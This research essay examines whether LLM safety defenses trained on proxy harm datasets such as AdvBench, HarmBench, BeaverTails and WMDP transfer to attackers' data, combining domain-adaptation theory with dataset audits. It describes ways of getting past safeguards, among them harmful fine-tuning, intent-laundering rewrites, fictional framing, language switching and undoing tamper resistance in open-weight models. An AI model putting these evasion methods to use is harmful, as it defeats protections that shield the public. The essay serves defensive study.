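# Whether defenses trained on proxy harm datasets hold up against an attacker's real data

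## Proxy harm datasets, attackers' data and the main kinds of defense

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person write malware, commit fraud or build a weapon. Developers therefore add defenses, almost all of which are built with machine learning and need examples of harm to learn from. These examples come from proxy harm datasets, which are curated collections that researchers write, generate or gather to stand in for the prompts or training examples a real attacker will use.

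The defender holds a collection of data, D_def, and has never seen the attacker's data, D_att. If the two differ systematically, which machine-learning researchers call a distribution shift, a defense that does well on D_def may do worse on D_att, sometimes much worse.

### Why defenders work with stand-ins

Several companies sell fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on the customer's own examples. They have to make the model safe before any customer turns up, which is partly why defenders use proxy data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) assumes that the provider has no access to the customer's data and does not know what fraction of it will be harmful. Some defenders respond by simulating the attack with a harmful dataset of their own. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this is hard to do well because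 the attack data is unknown and varies from one attacker to the next. The method in that paper needs no simulated attack set, but it still assumes a stock of harmful prompts paired with safe answers, so it relies on proxy data for a different purpose.

Collecting real attack data can also be dangerous. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to measure what models know about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but judged that a dataset of truly sensitive information would make malicious actors more capable. They instead wrote questions about precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous knowledge. Domain experts removed anything they thought sensitive, two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and the team took legal advice on US export controls. This process removed 122 biosecurity questions, which the team kept private. Models scored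 about the same on these as on the published ones, which is some evidence that the proxy is a fair one. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which tests whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) really work, uses even less sensitive questions, chosen so that a non-expert with Google could answer them perfectly in under an hour. Public proxies of this kind are deliberately mild, while the attackers who worry governments most are asking for much more dangerous information.

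The law also limits what developers can train on. In many countries, possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime, so a developer who wants to detect them cannot simply assemble a training set. Even linking to such images is a problem. LAION, an organization that publishes data for training AI models, had released a dataset of links to several billion images. At the end of 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,673 references to child abuse images in it. LAION took the dataset offline at once and asked users to delete their copies, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, and a later search found 2,236 links to remove.

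### Attackers who send prompts and attackers who retrain

What counts as the attacker's data depends on the attacker's access to the model. Many attackers can only send prompts, either in a chat window or through an API, the programming interface through which companies sell access. They have to get past the developer's safeguards to get an answer. For these attackers, D_att is a set of prompts.

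Other attackers can retrain the model, and for them D_att is a set of training examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe two ways in. The attacker can download a model with public weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or upload a dataset to a company's fine-tuning service, which trains a private copy and sells access to it. Training on harmful examples by either route is harmful fine-tuning. The upload is typically a mixture, which *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* writes as

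D_user = (1 − p) D_B + p D_H

where D_B is ordinary task data, D_H is harmful data and p is the harmful fraction.

When attackers fine-tune a model through the developer's service, the developer keeps some control because it runs the training and can screen the data. With OpenAI's service, Qi and colleagues could set only the number of passes over the data. A developer who releases the weights has no such control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable filters that sit outside the model. A survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also counts as attackers people who slip bad examples into somebody else's training data and people who publish tampered add-on modules for others to install. But the distinction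 between sending prompts and retraining the model matters most, because it determines which defenses can be used.

### Four families of defense

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. In the simplest version, the developer pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal and trains the model to make that refusal more probable given the prompt. The training objective covers only the prompts in the set, so the developer relies on the model to generalize to others. Developers also reuse one another's prompts, which can carry quirks of wording from older datasets into new ones. *STAR-1* (2025), which offers about a thousand safety examples for models that reason step by step, draws on older collections that range in size from 100 hand-written prompts to 14,800 prompts.

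Guard models and activation probes monitor the main model without changing it. A guard model is a separate model that classifies a prompt or an answer as harmful or harmless. An activation probe is much smaller. It computes a score, such as w·h + b, from a vector h of the language model's internal states and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Both are trained on labeled harmful and harmless examples, and the labels determine where the boundary between the two falls. A detector's false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a guard model that judges the question and answer together, reasoning that a safe answer can make an exchange harmless even when the question is harmful.

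With unlearning, the aim is to take the knowledge out, so that a model that someone talks out of refusing has nothing useful to give. Harmful data enters as the forget set, the examples that tell the method what to remove. The method that came with WMDP minimizes a sum of two terms, L = L_forget + α L_retain. The forgetting term is

L_forget = average over x in D_forget of ‖M_new(x) − (M_old(x) + c·h)‖²

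Here M(x) stands for the model's internal states on text x, and h is a direction from "expert" to "novice". The authors obtain h by prompting the old model to act as each and taking the difference between its states. The term pushes the model's states on hazardous text toward those of a novice, while L_retain keeps its states on ordinary Wikipedia text where they were. The forget set consisted of biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. It never included the test questions, because the authors wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge using limited samples. They warn that a badly specified forget set removes too little or too much, and their own method also removed a good deal of introductory virology knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the same documents as its forget set.

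Fine-tuning defenses, also called immunization or tamper resistance, change a model before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails or becomes harder. The defender usually simulates an attack by fine-tuning on D_def, then adjusts the weights to be released so that the simulated attack goes badly while ordinary uses still work. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a min-max problem in which the simulated attacker pushes the loss on the harmful task down and the defender tries to keep it up. Some methods don't simulate a full attack. According to the survey of the fine-tuning lifecycle, RepNoise pushes the model's internal states on harmful text toward random noise, and Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing when its internal states are disturbed. Both still depend on proxy data, since RepNoise needs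 pairs of safe and unsafe answers and Vaccine needs the usual prompts with refusals.

### The datasets that recur

Five collections turn up again and again in this research, some as training material, some as tests, and some as both.

- AdvBench came out with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Its main part is 520 one-sentence instructions, for example to write a social media post encouraging dangerous behavior. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes them as hand-curated, but the makers' own appendix reports that they wrote 50 and had an uncensored chat model produce more in the same style. Researchers use it to test refusals and, as in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), guard models.
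- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of which involve images. Some items resemble AdvBench's; others supply a context, such as a profile of an invented voter, and ask for a misleading email to suit. It is a test set for attacks and defenses, and its makers forbid tuning on 410 of the items.
- BeaverTails comes from Peking University. An item is a short question, a machine-written answer and crowdworkers' labels in 14 categories of harm; the larger release has about 334,000 labeled entries on some 16,900 different prompts. It serves for safety training, for guard models and, very often, for fine-tuning defenses.
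- HEx-PHI is the test set of Qi and colleagues. It has 330 instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and researchers use it to check whether a model still refuses after fine-tuning.
- WMDP, led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 4,157 four-option exam questions in its first version, on matters such as laboratory techniques and security tools. It cost over $200,000 to develop. It is the standard test for unlearning, and its companion documents are the standard forget set.

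How closely any of these resembles what attackers really send is a separate matter, and a disputed one.

### How the attacker's data can differ

The mildest shift is when the attacker's data covers the same sort of harm as the proxy dataset but comes from a different source. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) trained its fine-tuning defense on BeaverTails, then attacked it with harmful examples from PureBad-100, keeping the rest of the set-up unchanged. The protection held. With the harmful examples mixed into a sentiment-classification task, the harmful score was 2.73, compared with 15.79 for ordinary fine-tuning without the defense.

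The mix of harm categories can also shift, either because a new category appears or because the proportions change. Curated datasets tend to cover categories evenly, as HEx-PHI does with 30 prompts per category, but real users' prompts are not evenly spread. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) drew harmful prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large log of chatbot conversations, and had to cap each category because so many of the prompts involved hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation. A guard model that is weak on one of those three would do better on an evenly split benchmark than in deployment.

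An attacker's data can also differ from BeaverTails in length, number of turns and format. BeaverTails prompts average under 14 words, but an attacker can paste in ten pages. Its makers started from dialogues and kept only the opening question, so the dataset doesn't cover requests that an attacker works up to over several messages. The prompts are plain questions, and an attacker could present the same request as a table, a piece of code or a scene in a play. Language is another possible shift for any collection whose prompts are all in English.

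The last shift is in the task. About a quarter of AdvBench's prompts (129 of 520) are one-sentence requests for executable code, while a model working as a coding agent gets a folder of files and a list of things to fix. In practice these shifts occur together, and a test that changes the source, language and length all at once can't show which change weakened the defense.

### The transfer gap

Attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that get a harmful answer. In Mazeika and colleagues' version, a classifier c returns 1 if the answer carries out the requested behavior and 0 if not, and the rate is the average of c over the N attempts. Write A(M, D) for the attack success rate of a defended model M on data D. The simple transfer gap is then

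G = A(M, D_att) − A(M, D_def)

with the same defended model in both terms. To take invented numbers, a model that gives harmful answers to 4% of proxy prompts and 31% of the attacker's has a gap of 27 points. The D_def term should come from an in-distribution test, on new examples from the same source as the training data; otherwise G mixes up failure to transfer with plain memorization. The D_att term calls for an out-of-distribution test, on examples from a different source.

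The formula changes slightly for each family of defense. For a guard model or probe, the false negative rate replaces A. For unlearning, A becomes accuracy on hazardous questions, where random guessing on a four-option test scores 25%. For a fine-tuning defense, A(M, D) is the attack success rate after someone has fine-tuned M on D, measured on one fixed set of harmful prompts. Settings must also match, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted answer length alone could change attack success by up to 30%. Some datasets elicit more harmful answers from any model, defended or not, so a fuller measure also needs an undefended baseline.

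Researchers rarely have the attacker's real data (D_att) either, so they use a second public dataset in its place. Most published gaps are therefore gaps between two proxies.

### Innocent differences and chosen ones

Even an attacker who has never heard of the defense will have data that differs from the defender's, because they collected it elsewhere. A more capable attacker looks for data on which the defense is weak. In the notation above, they choose the D that maximizes A(M, D) from all the data that would serve their purpose. The immunization study by Li and colleagues tests these two cases separately. They first replaced the defender's images with independently collected ones, then altered images in ways that need no knowledge of the model, such as cropping, and finally altered them using signals from the released model itself, which requires open weights. Attackers can also choose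 data by less technical means. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, placed harmful material inside otherwise ordinary training examples, and representative guard models caught substantially less of it.

An innocent gap between the proxy data and real prompts can be hard to tell from one that an attacker exploits on purpose. One person writes to a chatbot in Zulu because it is her language, another because he has heard that the filter was trained on English, and their prompts may look alike. Deliberate use of Zulu, however, becomes more common as more people hear about the weakness. The distinction matters a good deal for measurement, because a test on one more public dataset estimates an innocent gap but gives only a lower bound on the gap an attacker could find by choosing the data. The bound is probably loosest for attackers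 with open weights, who can try one dataset after another unobserved on their own machines.

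## What learning theory says about transfer to new data

Learning theorists studied a version of the transfer gap, called domain adaptation, long before guard models existed. In domain adaptation, a classifier is trained on labeled examples of one kind and then used on examples of another kind, for which it has few or no labels. A typical case is a spam filter trained on one person's mail and used to sort someone else's. A guard model faces the same problem with harmful prompts, and so does a model with refusal training, if we count a refusal as labeling the prompt harmful.

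### A ceiling on the error

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let h be a classifier from some family H, for example all linear rules on a given set of features. Write ε_def(h) for its error rate on the proxy data and ε_att(h) for its error rate on the attacker's data. Leaving out a correction for sample size, the bound is

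ε_att(h) ≤ ε_def(h) + ½ d(D_def, D_att) + λ

An in-distribution test measures ε_def(h). The divergence d compares the two sets of prompts and needs no labels. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other on some fraction of the proxy data and some fraction of the attacker's data, and d is twice the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates on the two datasets for the best joint classifier, the member of H for which this sum is smallest. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both datasets, so training on the proxy data could not have found one.

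To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. On the attacker's data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½d more often than on the proxy data. On the proxy data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding h's error on the proxy data, h*'s error on each dataset, and ½d gives the right-hand side.

Suppose a guard model errs on 1% of proxy prompts, half the divergence is 0.30, and λ is 0.02. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.33, so the guard model errs on at most 33% of the attacker's prompts. Its actual error rate on them could be 1% or even zero, because the bound only sets a maximum.

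The ceiling is also hard to keep low. To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues mix the two sets of prompts and train a classifier to tell which set each prompt came from. Half the divergence is then 1 minus the sum of that classifier's two error rates. Strictly, the classifier has to be a rule that marks where two members of H disagree. A value of 0.30 therefore means that the best such classifier gets about 35% of each set wrong, so the two sets are fairly similar. If it got only 5% of each set wrong, half the divergence would be 0.90 and the ceiling would be 0.93, which is valid but too high to be useful. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, say that bounds of this type are usually vacuous on real data.

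Computing λ requires labels for the attacker's data, and the defender doesn't have those labels. The problem is general. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the field's bounds and marks most of them as containing a term that cannot be estimated.

Training features on which the two datasets look alike can shrink the divergence but raise the joint error λ. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which the features match and the error on the source data is low, but transfer still fails. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), earlier researchers found a much higher joint error on features trained to match than on features from an ordinary pretrained image network.

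### When no method can promise success

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning method can do without even one of these terms, under conditions that are fairly generous to the learner. The learner gets labeled examples from the source dataset and unlabeled examples from the target. It may also assume covariate shift, meaning that the correct label for a given input is the same in both datasets. For harm, this is roughly the assumption that whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on where it comes from.

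One theorem adds the assumption that λ is small, and the other adds instead that the divergence is small. Neither pair of assumptions is enough. For any learning method and any amount of data, some labeling of the target data gives the method at least a 50% chance of having an error rate of 50% or more. A small λ and a small divergence together are enough, even for the simplest learning method.

The proof constructs two cases in which the learner receives the same data. The source contains the odd-numbered points along a line, all labeled 0, and the target contains the even-numbered points, which are all labeled 0 in one case and all labeled 1 in the other. The two sets interleave so finely that a simple family of rules can hardly distinguish them, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no point appears in both sets. Whatever rule the learner produces, its error rates on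 the target in the two cases add up to 100%.

These worst-case results show that a bad labeling exists, but not how often one occurs. A follow-up by Ben-David and Urner, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, is harder to dismiss because it finds that the amount of data required can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate. Most defenders are also worse off than the learner in the theorems because they don't have even unlabeled prompts from the attacker, though a company with chat logs may have some.

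The theorems stop applying once the defender gets labeled examples from the target. The earlier paper by Ben-David and colleagues shows how to weight a few of these against a large amount of source data. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, a well-chosen mixture worked better than either kind alone. A handful of confirmed attacks could therefore help a defender a lot.

### Shortcuts in the proxy data

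Ordinary training data can be ambiguous in much the same way as the contrived labelings in those proofs. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller.

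They call a rule like this a shortcut, meaning that it does well on in-distribution tests but fails on out-of-distribution ones. In one real case they describe, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

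In a proxy harm dataset, every harmful prompt might be a one-sentence command and every harmless prompt a question from a homework forum. "Flag harmful requests" and "flag commands" would then give every example the same label, so they would have the same training loss and nothing in the data would favor the rule the defender wants. More prompts from the same two sources would not help, and an in-distribution test would not reveal the problem, because the two rules would also agree on the test set. Real datasets are messier, but a cue that is right most of the time can still be easier to learn than harmfulness, and researchers have found activation probes relying on such cues.

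The defender can break the coincidence by adding harmless commands and harmful questions to the training data, but must first notice the cue. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that size alone solves the problem, since very large datasets still contain many shortcuts.

### An attacker who looks for the weak slice

The attacker's data may differ from the defender's because the attacker chose it to evade the defense. Suppose a defender divides the harmful test prompts into 20 slices of equal size, say by topic and format. The guard model makes no errors on 19 slices and misses 40% of the prompts in the other, so its average error is 2%. If an attacker finds the weak slice and sends only prompts from it, the guard model misses 40% of them.

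Every prompt in this example could have come from the defender's own test set, and only the proportions differ. The weak slice is 5% of the defender's data and 100% of the attacker's. If H contains rules that can single out that slice, half the divergence is 0.95 and the ceiling is at least 0.97. The bound is consistent with the attack but is far too loose to predict how severe it will be.

Rosenfeld and Garg give a tighter bound for a defender who has unlabeled target data. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on the target data. If no simple critic can disagree much, the original probably has low error there. The bound almost always held across many image datasets, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. But their argument assumes that the true labels weren't chosen in response to the classifier.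 That assumption is much harder to defend when an attacker has experimented with a guard model and picks prompts because it gets them wrong.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees that hold even when an adversary can pick any test examples. Its classifier receives the whole unlabeled test set before labeling any of it and may abstain on examples unlike its training data. It makes few errors on the examples it labels and rarely abstains on data like its training data, but the guarantees don't limit how often it abstains on other data. For a chatbot, abstaining would presumably mean refusing or calling in a human reviewer, and much of that burden would fall on harmless users whose prompts resemble nothing in the proxy dataset.

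Worst-group training is a more practical reply. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of (average loss of model θ on group g)

In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize hair color, and the misleading cue is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the misleading cue is a word such as "never". The table gives test accuracy in percent, with early stopping added to the worst-group method.

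| Dataset | Standard training, average | Standard training, worst group | Worst-group training, average | Worst-group training, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Stopping early matters a great deal in worst-group training, because a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no loss to reduce in any group. Without extra regularization, worst-group training reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, the same as standard training.

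The method of Sagawa and colleagues protects against any mixture of the groups, since no mixture can be worse than the worst group. That covers the attacker with the 20 slices if the defender drew the same slices. The method requires a group label on every training example. A defender who grouped prompts by topic and language has no guarantee against an attacker who varies the format, and cannot create a group for an attack nobody has seen.

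### Why a small dataset might be enough

Defenses often transfer to new data, even though the theory above makes that seem unlikely. The usual explanation is that a large model has been pretrained on a vast amount of text about crime, weapons and cruelty, and may already have something like a general concept of harm. If so, training on a few thousand proxy examples only has to connect that concept to refusing. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the head of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" to capabilities that hardly change. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because pretraining provides further information about how the proxy data and the attacker's data relate.

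*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides some evidence that safety training can transfer to prompts unlike the training data. The researchers took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safeguards others had removed, and trained them on a cleaned-up mixture of two public datasets to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. They tested the models on the AdvBench, HEx-PHI and SorryBench benchmarks. A classifier could tell the benchmark prompts from the training prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When prompts are this easy to tell apart, the 2010 bound guarantees almost nothing. Yet the average rate of harmful answers fell from about 85% to 23.5% with standard training, and to 9.9% when the researchers presented the examples in stages from easy to hard.

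The models still did better on harm categories that the training data covered better. After standard training, they gave harmful answers to 16.5% of prompts in those categories and 29.7% of prompts in categories that were rare in the training data. Results also varied by model. After training on the same data, one model had a harmful response rate of 2.1% on AdvBench and another had 45.9%, a difference that the distance between the datasets can't explain.

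I would not read this as proof that the models learned a general concept of harm. All three had been through safety training before someone removed its effects, so the new training may have revived old refusals. Kumar and colleagues also don't report harmful response rates on held-out prompts from the training sources, so we can see from their figures how much protection carried over to new data, but we can't tell how much was lost.

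For the argument to work in general, a single simple rule on the model's internal features would have to separate harmful from harmless prompts in both the proxy data and the attacker's, so that λ in the bound is small. Training would also have to find that rule rather than a cue that is easier to learn and fits the proxy data equally well. The model's concept of harm would have to match the developer's policy, which is doubtful for questions that a chemistry student and a poisoner might both ask. Against a determined attacker, the rule would also have to work reliably on every kind of harmful prompt the attacker could usefully switch to.

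### Why retraining is a different problem

The theory above fits guard models, probes and refusal training reasonably well, because the defended model stays fixed while the prompts change, so the same h appears on both sides of the inequality. It does not fit harmful fine-tuning, because the attacker changes the model. The attacker applies a training procedure T of their choosing to the released model M, which produces a new model M′ = T(M, D_att). A low error rate for M on any set of prompts, however varied, puts no limit on the error rate of M′.

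Transfer to new data is still part of the problem. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) lists it among the conditions for a successful defense, which must protect against harmful examples from other domains as well as unseen examples from the same one. But the proxy dataset represents only the attacker's choice of data. Li and colleagues point out in their immunization study that the attacker also controls the training procedure and can alter the released weights before training begins. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues add that the defender moves first, so the attacker sees the finished defense before deciding how long to train. Each of the 15 defenses they survey relies on a limited model of the attacker, expressed in one of four loss templates.

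The "wrapper" idea also suggests a weakness, because if a small dataset is enough to train a model to refuse, another small dataset may be enough to undo that training.

Theorists of retraining therefore study how quickly an attacker can train a model to be harmful. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat a defense as an attempt to increase the number of training steps that harmful fine-tuning needs. They prove that their own method slows training by people who aren't trying to defeat it, but also that an attacker who knows enough can undo a broad class of such defenses, including theirs. The resources needed to do so grow only in proportion to the size of the model.

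Removing harmful knowledge from a model doesn't guarantee that it will resist an attacker's training, at least when the evidence is a measurement of what the model contains at release. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, construct a model that contains no harmful information by either of two formal measures but regains the harmful capability in a single training step. They conclude that a guarantee would require limits on the attacker's training, which a developer can't impose once the weights are public.

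## Audits of the harm datasets themselves

Learning theorists can prove that the distance between proxy data and an attacker's data matters, but they can't say how far apart the two are in practice. Some researchers have studied the harm datasets directly to find out. The most detailed audit is *Intent Laundering* (2026), in which Golchin and Wetter of the data-labeling company Labelbox examine whether AdvBench and HarmBench resemble real attacks.

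### Overt wording and duplicates

Golchin and Wetter give three criteria for a realistic attack. The attacker hides a harmful purpose behind a benign-looking request (ulterior intent), designs the request to get past safety filters (well-crafted), and sends something unlike everyday user prompts (out-of-distribution). They take these criteria from earlier writing on security and machine learning and don't compare the datasets with a sample of real attacks. The first and third criteria conflict slightly, since a request that looks harmless will often look like an everyday prompt.

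Golchin and Wetter's main complaint is about "triggering cues", which are words or phrases with openly negative or sensitive connotations. Some are negative in themselves, such as "steal", and others become so in context, such as "without getting caught". The evidence is word clouds of the 40 most frequent words, word pairs and word triples in the two datasets combined. Cues are prominent in all three, though word clouds don't show what share of the prompts contain one. Golchin and Wetter say even minimally capable attackers rarely use such cues.

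A prompt counted as a duplicate if a vector representing its meaning was similar enough to that of at least one other prompt in the same dataset. At a similarity threshold of 0.99, over 11% of AdvBench prompts were duplicates, and at 0.95, over 45% were. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 89% were duplicates, compared with just over 6% of an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85 compared with 3.5% for its math sample. AdvBench's result is not surprising, given that a chatbot wrote most of its prompts in the style of 50 examples.

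Duplicate prompts make measured attack success rates less precise. This is a clearer problem than the one Golchin and Wetter raise, that duplication fails the out-of-distribution criterion, because prompts can closely resemble one another and still be nothing like everyday traffic. After merging duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, they had 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts left, but all 200 of the standard HarmBench prompts. If the duplicates add no information, a measured attack success rate of 4% on AdvBench has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 520 independent prompts.

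*Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, reports a more extreme case. The texts in one released set of attack prompts shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests, but 520 of them are the entire AdvBench dataset, so many of them are also near-copies by Golchin and Wetter's measure.

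### Measured safety after rewriting

Golchin and Wetter next had GPT-5.1 rewrite each prompt so that it implied the harmful purpose without stating it. They sent the originals and the rewrites to ten models released between 2024 and 2026. They also tested StrongREJECT, which they had not used when designing the rewriting, and left out 25 prompts it shares with AdvBench. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

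| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten | StrongREJECT, original | StrongREJECT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 | 82.6 | 11.0 | 78.5 | 0.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Sonnet 4 on StrongREJECT) | 2.4 | 79.7 | 8.5 | 70.5 | 1.0 | 74.0 |
| Grok 4 | 17.9 | 90.8 | 36.0 | 80.0 | 20.5 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 81.2 | 0.5 | 89.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
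| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1 | 91.8 | 14.0 | 80.5 | 1.7 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 89.4 | 5.0 | 79.5 | 0.3 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3 | 92.3 | 21.5 | 81.0 | 8.7 | 96.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5 | 87.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 | 1.4 | 84.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5 | 85.0 | 4.5 | 78.5 | 0.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0 | 95.7 | 0.5 | 83.0 | 0.7 | 94.1 |
| Mean | 3.9 | 87.5 | 10.6 | 79.1 | 3.5 | 88.1 |

Attack success rates on the original prompts are a poor guide to rates on the rewritten ones. On HarmBench, GPT-4o tied for the lowest rate before rewriting and had the highest afterward. The scoring was also stricter for the rewritten prompts, since an answer counted as a success only if the judge rated it both unsafe and practical in the real world, while answers to the originals only had to be unsafe.

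When Golchin and Wetter also let the rewriter retry its failures, the attack success rate reached at least 90% for every model on every dataset. This result is weaker evidence about the datasets because it reflects a persistent attacker who adapts to each refusal.

### Did the rewriting isolate realism?

Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend more on triggering cues than on malicious intent. If they are right, the cues are shortcuts in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. But their rewriting both replaces loaded wording with neutral wording and moves the request from the real world into an invented setting. Fiction is an old way of getting around refusals, so the invented setting may account for part of the rise in compliance. Testing prompts with only one of the two changes would show how much.

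The rewriting also deliberately makes the requests more ambiguous. The judge is given a statement of the original harmful purpose, while the model under test is given only the rewritten prompt, which a game designer could plausibly have sent. A model that answers may have failed to detect malice because the prompt contained no cue, or it may have made a reasonable inference about who sends such prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the difficulty of inferring intent, though it doesn't mention cues. It says that safety training focused on refusals can be brittle when the user's intent is obscured, and that OpenAI now trains models to make the answer itself safe, whatever the user intended.

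Even if this objection is right, the answers could still do harm. Golchin and Wetter's judge rated at least 98% of the unsafe answers as practical, averaged across models, and an attacker can use such instructions even if the question was vague. The objection does affect the remedy. Adding prompts without cues to a training set would help if models rely on wording, but if the real problem is ambiguity, it might only make them refuse more innocent people.

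The evidence that the rewrites kept the original intent is fairly weak. GPT-5.1 wrote the rewrites and also judged the answers, with instructions to rate an answer as safer if the rewrite had lost the original purpose. Three human experts checked 100 of the models' answers. Their majority view matched the judge's 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality. This check tested how answers were scored and didn't directly test whether each rewrite still asked for the same thing. High agreement is also easier to reach than it looks, because if the experts found 88 of the 100 answers unsafe, a judge that called every answer unsafe would agree with them 88% of the time.

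Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, separately checked whether rewording a request preserved its intent. They prepared four alternative versions of each of 370 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Claude, which was not among the five models tested, classified 92% to 94% of the first three kinds as keeping the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Averaged over the five models, the rate of unsafe answers was between 8% and 13% for every wording.

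Both studies tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Zhou and colleagues asked questions indirectly, GPT-4o's unsafe answers rose from 5.4% to 6.2% and Gemini's fell from 15.1% to 10.8%, far from the jump of 80 to 95 points in *Intent Laundering*. They suggest that studies which don't verify intent report inflated attack success. Their own design probably understates it, because it cut answers off after 256 tokens (words or parts of words), perhaps before the harmful detail appeared. Translation also keeps the cues, since a request to steal something is just as overt in Chinese. So the study doesn't refute the claim about cues, but it makes it unlikely that these models refuse only the exact phrasing of the benchmarks.

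Wording still affected the answers to individual requests. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe answer in at least one other wording. Repeating the original wording five times produced no such changes in the two models where the researchers tried it. A benchmark that uses only one wording of each request therefore somewhat understates the failure rate, even when the cues stay in.

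### Curated prompts and real traffic

Comparing datasets with real conversations tests their realism more directly. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *ToxicChat*, using real queries to an open-source chatbot. Most toxicity benchmarks at the time came from social media. The chatbot queries differed a good deal from social media text, and models trained on the existing toxicity datasets did poorly on them.

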